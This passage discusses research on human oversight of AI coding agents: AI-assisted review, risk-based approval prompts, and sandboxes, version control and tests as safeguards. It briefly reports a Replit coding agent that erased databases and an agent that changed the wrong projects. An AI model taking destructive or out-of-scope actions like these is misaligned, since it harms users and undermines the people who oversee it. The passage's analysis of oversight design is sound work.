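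**AI-assisted review.** Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* used AI to write review comments, understand changes and decide what deserved attention, and they reported that it improved quality and speed. An AI explanation can help a reviewer understand a change, but an AI review can also replace a human one, as it partly did at the company with the output target. Agreement between two AI systems can also be weak evidence that an answer is right, because both could make the same mistake. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers. An AI reviewer can also lack context that the decision depends on. Without information about the shop's sale at noon, it won't recognize that an hour matters.

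A system could ask for approval only when an action is risky, sensitive or hard to undo. Salerno and colleagues' survey partly supports this idea, since people already pay more attention to deleting and writing than to reading. Deciding in advance which actions matter is harder. The people in Yan's experiment didn't do this well, and an hourly refresh would count as routine under most rules.

Some designers would also relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Salerno and colleagues point out that past clicks on "allow" are a poor measure of reliability, because people may click out of tiredness. Checking the results later would be a better measure. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, but warn that monitoring reviewers can turn into workplace surveillance.

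Of these remedies, having the agent state its interpretation is the most clearly connected to common ground and has some direct experimental support, though from only 16 people. A sensible combination would be for the agent to state in its plan the few assumptions that could change the user's decision, and for an automatic check to test whether it followed the plan. None of these studies tested that combination.

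### Protecting users without understanding

Some developers think human understanding is the wrong safeguard. The software company StrongDM tells its agents, "Code must not be reviewed by humans", according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. One developer in the Microsoft interviews was more cautious, saying that people could treat the code itself as a black box if they reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them.

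There are good reasons to rely on technical safeguards for coding agents. An isolated environment, or sandbox, limits what an agent can reach. Version control keeps earlier copies of the code, so a developer can undo a change. Tests reject programs that fail to meet their requirements. A developer may tire after approving fifty requests, but these safeguards work the same way each time, and they don't depend on the agent's account of what it has done. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) suggests that a narrow coding agent with tests and a diff may be easier to verify than a more capable agent that clicks through a user's account.

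The argument is strongest for prototypes in an isolated copy of a project, because the developer can throw away a bad result. One developer in the Microsoft interviews was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration whose design didn't matter. The argument also holds for absolute limits. Someone who never wants an agent to see her passwords is safer if the agent can't open the file containing them than if she has to recognise every command that might read it.

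Being able to restore the old code is a weaker safeguard when the new code affects other people. Helen could restore the old checkout page within minutes, but that wouldn't undo the purchases of customers who had already paid the wrong price. Some actions can't easily be undone even inside the computer system. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that erased databases. Developers therefore have to ask whether they can reverse an action's effects, not only whether they can restore the code.

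Limits on access also can't express the whole purpose of a task. The agent that changed the wrong projects stayed inside the workspace it was allowed to use. Zhu and Cai accept that a barrier isn't enough. They say that verification should compare what happened with the goal, and that a button for taking over doesn't prove effective control. They think people should let agents do more only as evidence grows that the agents' authority is limited, that failures will come to light, and that people can recover from them.

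Tests can catch some of what access limits miss, but only if somebody has worked out what to require. Helen's tests might check that the page loads quickly and that the total adds up, and both would pass even if the price was out of date. If the agent wrote the tests, it could build the same assumption into them. The developer who wanted to treat code as a black box saw this problem and insisted that the tests capture exactly what the product's managers and designers want. The people who wrote and approved the tests would then share the common ground, and Helen might need very little with the agent. A test that compared every displayed price with the database would have caught the hourly refresh, but somebody at the shop would first have had to decide how old a price could be.
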